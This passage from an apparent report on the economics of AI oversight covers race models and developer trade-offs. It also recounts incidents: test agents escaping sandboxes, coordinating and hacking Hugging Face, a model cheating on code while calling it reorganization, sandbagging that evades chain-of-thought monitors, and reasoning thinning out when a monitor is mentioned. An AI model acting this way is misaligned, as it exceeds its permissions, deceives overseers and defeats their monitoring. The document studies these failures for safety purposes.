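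A penalty of more than 8 for dropping oversight would lead each firm to keep it. With a penalty of 9, a firm whose rival keeps oversight earns 45 by dropping it and 46 by keeping it. If the rival drops oversight, the firm earns 29 by dropping it too and 30 by keeping it. Better techniques could also lead firms to keep oversight, without any penalty. If k falls to 0.5 and m to 1, their sum is 1.5, well below 6, and each firm keeps oversight.

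Lowering k alone is not enough, because a firm that lost 10 in sales by keeping oversight would still drop it even if it cost nothing to run. In practice m would probably fall along with k, because customers leave when the product gets worse or more expensive. But a monitor that is cheap to run but slow could have a low k and a high m.

Making each firm pay for the harm it does to the other is not enough either. A firm that drops oversight would then lose d + e = 12, which is still less than the 14 it gains, because winning the rival's customers is worth so much. The game also leaves out harm to everyone else, so oversight worth less than 4 to the two firms might still be worth having for the public.

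Nor would it help for the firms to trust each other, since dropping oversight pays 8 more in either case. Askell and colleagues use a more general version of this game, in which trust can matter. They write p for the chance that the rival will cooperate, and a firm cooperates when

p × (both keep) + (1 − p) × (keep alone) > p × (drop alone) + (1 − p) × (both drop)

Suppose customers punish a firm for being conspicuously the only one without oversight, reducing its earnings by another 10. Dropping oversight alone now earns 44, less than the 46 each firm earns when both keep it, but keeping it alone still earns only 30. The condition becomes 46p + 30(1 − p) > 44p + 38(1 − p), which holds when p is above 0.8, so each firm will keep oversight if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. A credible public commitment could then change what both firms do, though it would not in the original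 game.

Companies also compete over more than one generation of models. Suppose both firms in the original game keep oversight until one drops it, after which both go without it for good. The first firm to drop it gains 8 now and loses 8 in every later generation. Keeping oversight is more profitable if the firm values earnings from the next generation at more than half as much as earnings from this one. If the rival needs two generations to notice, the firm gains the 8 twice and the threshold rises to about 71%. The incentive to keep oversight therefore depends on how soon outsiders can tell that a company has stopped checking its models, and they may not be able to tell at all.

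Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in practice cooperation comes in degrees, that a company can fail to cooperate without intending to, and that rivals may disagree about whether it has kept its word. All of this applies to oversight. A company may keep its monitor but run it on a cheaper model, or train a new model whose reasoning turns out harder to read than planned.

### Races and what rivals know

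Economists and political scientists have built more elaborate models of such races. The best known comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Unlike pure profit-seekers, teams can also mind a rival's success. The model calls the degree to which they mind "enmity", and at maximum enmity a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

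Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous in their model. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and skill varies over the same range as safety. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both skills are public, the chance is 67%. The more skilled team can then see exactly how much safety it can maintain without losing its lead. That amount depends on the gap in skill, which averages only a third of the range. Teams that don't know their relative skill have less reason to cut safety so close to that limit.

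Extra competitors usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own skill. In that case only the less skilled teams take risks, and in a large field a less skilled team seldom wins. When enmity is half its maximum and skill varies six times as much as safety, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives about a 2% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

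These results depend on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a team that is behind can still win. They vary how decisive a lead is. In their formula, a half-point lead gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. When everyone's capabilities are published, rivals that find they are far apart compete less, and rivals that find they are close cut back on safety. Unless a lead is highly decisive, publishing capabilities is on balance safer than each side knowing only its own. They wrote about states, but AI companies also can't fully see their rivals' progress.

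Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a different reason to favor openness. Their two firms care only about profit and can speed up or slow down development at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is high, the firms hold back without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

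The models differ on information because their players can do different things with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its safety level once, so it uses information mainly to find out how far it can cut safety and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond if one cheats. AI companies release models repeatedly, so their situation seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, at least until one of them expects a permanent lead. But that model still requires firms to believe that the danger is large and shared, and an ordinary failure of oversight, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, would mostly hurt the company responsible.

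Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the racing comes from the contest itself and how much from firms ignoring the harm they do to others. These correspond roughly to m and e in the invented game. In the paper's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a single rule that bound all three and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4%.

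Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that gap in risk, which fits the invented game, where the rival's customers were the stronger temptation. But the share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the speed the scenario assumed, so any speed not due to the other motives is attributed to the contest. The numbers are therefore illustrations. A more reliable result may be that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

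### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Developers drop oversight when it worsens performance too much, but several of these researchers doubt that reducing the performance loss makes AI safer. Their reason is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. For example, a company with a good monitor might let its agents make payments or change live software, which it would not have allowed without one.

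The effect doesn't need a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy after others have done the safety work:

chance of survival = exp(−capability ÷ safety work)

expected benefit = chance of survival × (capability + value of life without AI)

The laboratory does best when capability equals safety work minus the value of life without AI. If that value is 1 and the laboratory has 2 units of safety work, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. Doubling the safety work to 4 units leads it to choose a capability of 3, which lowers the chance of survival to 47%.

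This result depends on the particular formula and on the developer having held back a good deal for safety. A developer already building the most capable system it can has no room to take more risk, so safety work simply helps. The essay's author thinks safety concerns aren't holding developers back much now, but this could change as systems become more powerful and dangerous.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model of competing firms. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a breakthrough that makes AI safer at every level of performance also makes it cheaper for a firm to increase performance, and competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. The exception is a firm at its *performance boundary*, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. So safety research may do the most good among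 companies that care least about safety. In some versions of the model, the breakthrough even raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) make the cost of safety an explicit part of the calculation. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and a "safety tax" sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises:

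safety = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

Here safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, θ is the safety tax, and A and B measure how productive the developer is. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. With no safety tax, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%. With θ at 2, they fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. Under a high safety tax, cheaper computing therefore makes the race more dangerous even if no developer cuts the share it spends on safety.

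Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing the more careful developer can reduce safety, and often does when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rivals. A subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead lets it compete less hard and spend on safety. They solved their model numerically for chosen settings, and it assumes a prize of fixed size, so a better AI model raises a developer's chance of winning without increasing the prize.

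These models suggest that a cheaper monitor's effect on risk depends on how the company uses it. If the company keeps its agents in the same jobs, risk falls. If it uses the monitor to justify giving them riskier jobs, some of that safety gain disappears, and if the monitor is worse than the company believes, the result could be more dangerous than having no monitor. None of the models shows how large the effect is for real AI companies.

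### How readily customers switch

In the invented game, a firm that pays 4 for oversight will keep it as long as it loses less than 2 in sales (4% of its earnings). In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. This assumes that customers switch readily enough to cause a much larger loss.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software can send requests to models from many companies. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed there, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. Taken literally, this would put the loss from a small price difference well under 4%, but the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. It doesn't show what would happen if one company raised its price by 10%,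 or made its model slightly worse, while its rivals changed nothing.

Customers paid far more per token for closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, than for open ones that anyone can download. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models averaged $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Customers stay with closed models partly because switching is difficult. A customer that changes supplier may have to leave behind its chat history, reconnect its coding tools, set up new access permissions and rewrite tests tuned to the old model's behavior.

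That loyalty didn't last. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in January 2026, but only 23% by July. Their traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while the total grew almost eightfold. A company in such a market can lose market share without losing any customers, because the new business goes to its rivals. But some customers did leave, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

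These were responses to huge price differences, and OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch. The price difference was smaller for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it generated text at less than half the speed. Within days Moonshot had more demand than it could serve and paused new subscriptions. Evidently, many customers were willing to accept a slow model. The pause also shows that a rival may lack the computing power to take all the customers who want to leave, which limits m for a time.

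Customers can send a supplier less work without leaving it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once and adopted new ones within weeks. Some new models mainly drew users from competitors, while others brought in new users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users of chat assistants and found that 82% used at least two models and 53% at least three. The sample was small and unusually comfortable with technology, so it probably overstates how common it is to use several models. People who already pay for two assistants can move a task from one to the other in seconds.

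Other customers rarely switch models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to companies that host open models and found that DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models still led the sample, ahead of the newer V3.2. Moving from one DeepSeek model to the next should be one of the easiest switches to make. Perhaps the old models were good enough, or customers didn't want to retest a working product. In either case, they passed up small improvements, so a developer serving them could probably offer a slightly slower or less accurate model without losing many of them.

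The evidence therefore supports a low m for customers with settled products and a higher one for those who route each task to the best or cheapest model. It doesn't isolate the loss caused by a small drop in quality. A company could measure that by selling two versions of the same model, one slightly slower and easier to monitor, and seeing which one customers choose. Without such a test, a developer that fears losing customers may drop a check they would have tolerated.

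## What developers have paid and refused to pay so far

Developers' past choices give some idea of what they will give up for oversight and safety, although most of the detailed evidence is about OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence also overrepresents the sacrifices companies made, because a company doesn't need to announce a check it never built.

### InstructGPT

In an early case, OpenAI took on development costs and avoided much of the loss in performance by mixing GPT-3's original data back into InstructGPT's training. This largely shielded customers, who compare how well models work and don't see what the developer spent on labelers and computing power.

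Training on human preferences became a standard part of post-training at other developers too. But since customers preferred InstructGPT, a company with no interest in alignment would also have had a reason to build it. The case shows that OpenAI would spend money on developing a product that was both better and more aligned.

### Hiding the chain of thought

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It decided not to train the model's chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw text.

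These decisions support each other. Reasoning that nobody has trained to look presentable may contain insults, false accusations or dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out. A company that showed this reasoning to customers would soon want to clean it up, but penalizing bad thoughts taught Baker and colleagues' model to hide its cheating. If customers never see the raw text, the company has less reason to interfere with it.

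Hiding the text also stops competitors from training their own models on it, a practice called *distillation*. When OpenAI announced o1, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the text, along with user experience and the option of monitoring. The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that users can't see Claude's full chain of thought because Anthropic needs to prevent distillation.

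Secrecy therefore explains hiding the reasoning at least as well as safety does. It doesn't explain the restraint in training, since a company that cared only about secrecy could train the hidden reasoning however it liked. And a company that wanted only to monitor the reasoning could let independent researchers read it while hiding it from customers.

OpenAI gives up whatever it would have gained by penalizing bad reasoning. Nobody has published how large that loss is for a leading model. Because OpenAI also hides the reasoning, users and outside researchers can't check it themselves.

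OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* calls the restraint an "ongoing commitment". The study also suggests why untouched reasoning is useful. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the chain of thought, such as to write it in lowercase or avoid certain words. The leading models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then broke it again. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may also struggle to keep a harmful plan out of it, though the researchers acknowledge that following such instructions is only a stand-in for evading a monitor.

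OpenAI promised to publish this measure in the *system card* of each future frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Running an extra test takes few resources and doesn't make the product worse.

At least one rival had the same policy on training. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought.

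### Training on it by accident

Both companies then broke this rule by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that can read the reasoning may penalize what the model reveals there, as Baker and colleagues' monitor did.

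Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier lapses. Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to graders, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but they came near the end of training, when they may have had more influence.

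Redwood Research guesses that somebody could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that none of 100 random episodes has it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood Research thinks it would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most such faults before training.

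Customers would not have noticed that expense. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Anthropic also relied little on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Competition may have made everyone hurry, but the disclosures don't show that it did.

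Anthropic kept looking and found more leaks. Its risk report of August 2026, which thezvi quotes at length, revised the estimates:

| Model | Estimated share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had thought almost all the leaks were removed, then discovered others. According to thezvi, the company believes the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, according to the investor site Webull.

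Anthropic did sacrifice more to correct a different mistake. It had prepared data to teach a model to admit bad behavior, but because of a bug, the data also taught the bad behavior. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still went back to a point before the faulty data and restarted the training that produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those models' training still included exposed reasoning, perhaps because Anthropic hadn't found those leaks in time.

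OpenAI's lapse was similar. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that OpenAI built an automatic detector for this kind of training, ran it on past training and found that some graders had read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score.

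Redwood Research's reviewer said this removed about 80% of the extra concern, but pointed out that an average score can miss rare changes. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts this grader scored, or 15 in every million attempts overall. Marking those 15 down could teach the model to stop mentioning the wish while barely changing the average. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

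Even if developers fully kept their promise not to train directly on the chain of thought, other training would still put pressure on the reasoning. Training a model on its final answers can change how it reasons, and a model trained on an older model's output may pick up the older model's habits. Redwood Research thinks these effects could matter more than the accidents. They would probably also be harder to remove, since developers depend on both kinds of training. The promise may therefore cover the part that is easiest to protect.

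### Less time for testing

Developers have more openly cut testing before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could explain some of the reduction, as could more frequent releases with smaller changes between models. But automated tests mostly find problems that someone thought to test for.

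Developers have also published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier one. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

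It is unclear whether one company's delay in publishing test results encouraged the others. Writing up tests costs very little compared with training a model, so the delay mainly saved time and attention before a launch. The developer could release its product sooner, but customers and the public had to rely on a model whose test results they could not yet read.

### The promise of computing power

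OpenAI's most expensive public promise was to give its Superalignment team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. It set up the team that month to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. Leike, who had written about alignment taxes, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to that amount. It received a much smaller share of a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike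 wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the computing power in the fourth year. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI may have been on schedule when it closed the team, but under an even split the team should have received about 4% in its first ten months.

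Internal politics may also explain part of the shortfall. Most of Kahn's sources thought the problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had then lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said there had been shortages from the start. OpenAI's leaders also came to favor testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Still, OpenAI refused to give the team its share, which would have left fewer chips for training and running products but would not have visibly worsened any particular answer customers received.

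### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 tested whether a developer will give up more performance for oversight after actual harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models worked as agents inside *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Some got out, exchanged messages through an internal file service, searched outside systems for solutions to their test tasks and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

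METR's investigation counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

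OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this with less disruption. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test and its message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the agents overloaded the file service in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. Within days, agents were attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't detect the continuing activity until July 19. Stopping the test in June would have delayed some research without affecting customers.

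OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

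The chains of thought were very useful afterwards because they showed that some agents had recognized the problem, which their actions alone would not have shown. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and then stayed focused on the goal. Another stopped because it thought an action was unauthorized, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". Investigators also searched the reasoning from earlier training and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission, behavior that training had sometimes rewarded.

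OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all other tool use too. Serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A false alarm could interrupt an expensive experiment. OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring, but gave no figure.

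It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Work on customer products continued. Fortune (2026) reported experts' estimates that the investigation alone had used $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

OpenAI probably had other reasons for the changes besides the harm. The agents had also compromised its own systems, so the new monitoring protected the company as well as outsiders. OpenAI attributed some of the changes to the hacking abilities of the coming Astra model. It had already slowed Astra's release because of those abilities and told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, by contrast, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause.

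Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the training pause a positive sign. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed either company would allow enough time in the future, and listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

The incident led a rival to check its own records. According to thezvi, Anthropic then discovered that Claude models had hacked real websites during a test in which they had unintended internet access. In a later review of such incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. A monitor looking only for an admission of wrongdoing might not have flagged this.

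Anthropic had also accepted a small delay that year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour alignment review before a model can work more widely as an agent inside the company. But Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters.

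### What makes a developer pay

Most of the sacrifices developers have made for oversight were small, went unnoticed by customers or came with benefits for the developers themselves. But some of the sacrifices they refused also fit at least one of these descriptions, so these factors alone don't explain which ones developers accept.

OpenAI wanted the Superalignment team's computing power for other things, even though customers would not have been worse off if the team had used it. At Anthropic, a few weeks of one person's time might have prevented most of the accidental training on chains of thought. Even work this small can go undone simply because it is nobody's job. But developers do sometimes accept a large sacrifice, as OpenAI did with its pause.

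Benefit to the developer explains more of these decisions. InstructGPT sold better than the plain model, hidden reasoning is harder to copy, and monitoring protects the company's own computers. The expected benefits of the Superalignment team's work were years away, and rivals would have shared them. Yet monitoring the hacking tests would have been just as useful to OpenAI in June as in August. Between those months, the company changed its view of how much it stood to lose.

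In the invented game between two firms, this is a rise in d, the loss a firm expects if it drops oversight. A serious incident can raise d enough to justify a large expense, but the effect may fade if nothing else goes wrong. The pause was also easier to accept because customers could keep using the existing models, which limited the sales OpenAI would lose to rivals.

The delay to Astra did affect customers, so OpenAI was willing to make them wait when it saw a serious danger. But delaying a model is different from releasing a worse one, and no developer in these cases knowingly released a less capable model because its reasoning was easier to check.

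## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the choice of a less readable design

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also much more capable. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Some of Astra's ability may have come from a design called *recurrent depth*, which lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. If so, OpenAI gave up some oversight for performance, although safety researchers had hoped developers would do the opposite.

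### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, uses some of its layers several times. In a typical design, the lower layers turn the token into a long list of numbers. A block of middle layers then transforms that list repeatedly, using the same parameters each time and taking the output of one round as the input to the next. After a set number of rounds, the upper layers turn the list into the next token.

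In an invented example, an ordinary model has 60 layers and a looped model has 40, the middle 20 of which run three times. The looped model needs about a third less memory for its layers, but each token passes through 10 + 3 × 20 + 10 = 80 layers, so the looped model saves computing power only if it writes fewer tokens. If the ordinary model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, it makes 60,000 passes through a layer. The looped model makes 40,000 passes if it needs 500 tokens, and the same 60,000 if it needs 750. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

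The same loop leaves a monitor with less evidence. Suppose a calculation has 75 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer of a network can do one step. An ordinary model with 60 layers does 60 steps, writes down an intermediate result that a monitor can read, and finishes on the next token. The looped model finishes within a single token, so the monitor sees only the answer. Researchers call this unwritten reasoning *neuralese*, and some had long feared that competition would push companies towards it.

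### The leak and the reply

The Information, a technology news site, reported on September 1 that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with an expletive.

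Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both helped write the 2025 position paper on protecting readable reasoning, and Constantin (2026) made this irony the focus of *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

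Depth here means how many steps a model can take in a row before it has to write something. If GPT-4 could take 100, Astra could take at most 200, while a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would allow up to 200,000. By this measure, Astra still has to write down most of a long calculation and is not a neuralese model.

But depth doesn't show how much a model gets done in those steps. A better-trained network can reach the same answer in fewer steps. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and two networks of equal depth could differ greatly in what they can work out without writing down intermediate steps. The figure also comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it.

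Pachocki's quick reply may have been meant for rivals as well as critics. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a post on LessWrong, interprets it as an attempt to prevent misunderstandings that could start a race to the bottom on monitorability. A company that believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning would have less reason to keep its own models' reasoning readable.

### What the tests found

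Two days after the leak, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge the model from its chain of thought. OpenAI had compared three kinds of monitor: one was given only the reasoning, one only the model's actions and outputs, and one everything. The two with access to the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. The monitor without it did better, but in one test this was because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding a forbidden act.

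Most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap between the two models mostly disappeared for longer ones. A developer could therefore recover some of the lost monitorability by making Astra reason at greater length, but this would use more computing power and make customers wait longer for answers.

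Longer reasoning did not restore all of the lost readability. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them. On programming tasks that Astra could complete only by cheating, it often described the cheat as ordinary reorganization of the code, whereas Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting around a constraint. OpenAI did not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

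Astra also had far more control than earlier models over what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI repeated its earlier test of whether a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told not to reason about the question at all. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. In March, OpenAI had called the low scores of earlier models "good news" for monitoring, but that reassurance did not apply to Astra.

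Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a competition mathematics problem the model could solve without writing any reasoning. AISI measured difficulty by the time a person would need. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the estimate for Astra might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training and remembered the answers. How much this affected the result is unknown, but in OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

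This makes the "factor of two" less reassuring. Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet without writing out its reasoning, it can solve problems more than eight times as long as its immediate predecessor could. Depth is a good guide to what a monitor will miss only if contamination explains most of that increase.

OpenAI then instructed the model to misbehave without being noticed. In one test, Astra had to answer questions about dangerous subjects wrong on purpose. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first stage of OpenAI's working monitoring system, which also sees actions, caught almost none from either model, so part of this weakness predates Astra. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

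Sabotage was easier to catch, because it usually leaves evidence in the model's actions. A specialized monitor with access to everything caught almost all of it, although OpenAI's working system sometimes didn't rate it urgent enough to page the security team. Astra also couldn't conceal reasoning it needed to write down. When researchers had it secretly solve hard mathematics problems while programming, the monitor with access to everything always detected it.

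OpenAI concluded that the danger may be largely confined to misbehavior that takes little written reasoning. This is a real limit, but each improvement in unwritten reasoning expands what a model could do without leaving a trace in its chain of thought.

In one test, researchers instructed Astra to attack a planted target. In some runs they also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but they didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less in those runs, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts contained no written reasoning at all. The monitor that saw everything still caught all of those attacks.

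### Better behavior in place of better visibility

OpenAI justified the release by citing evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On hacking problems chosen for their difficulty, Sol attacked a planted, off-limits target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. When both models redid 54,218 programming tasks that OpenAI staff had given to AI agents, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The company described alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer.

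The flags are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI's monitor looked for misbehavior by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may flag less even if the model behaves no better. The result for the planted target doesn't have this problem, since an attack shows up in the model's actions.

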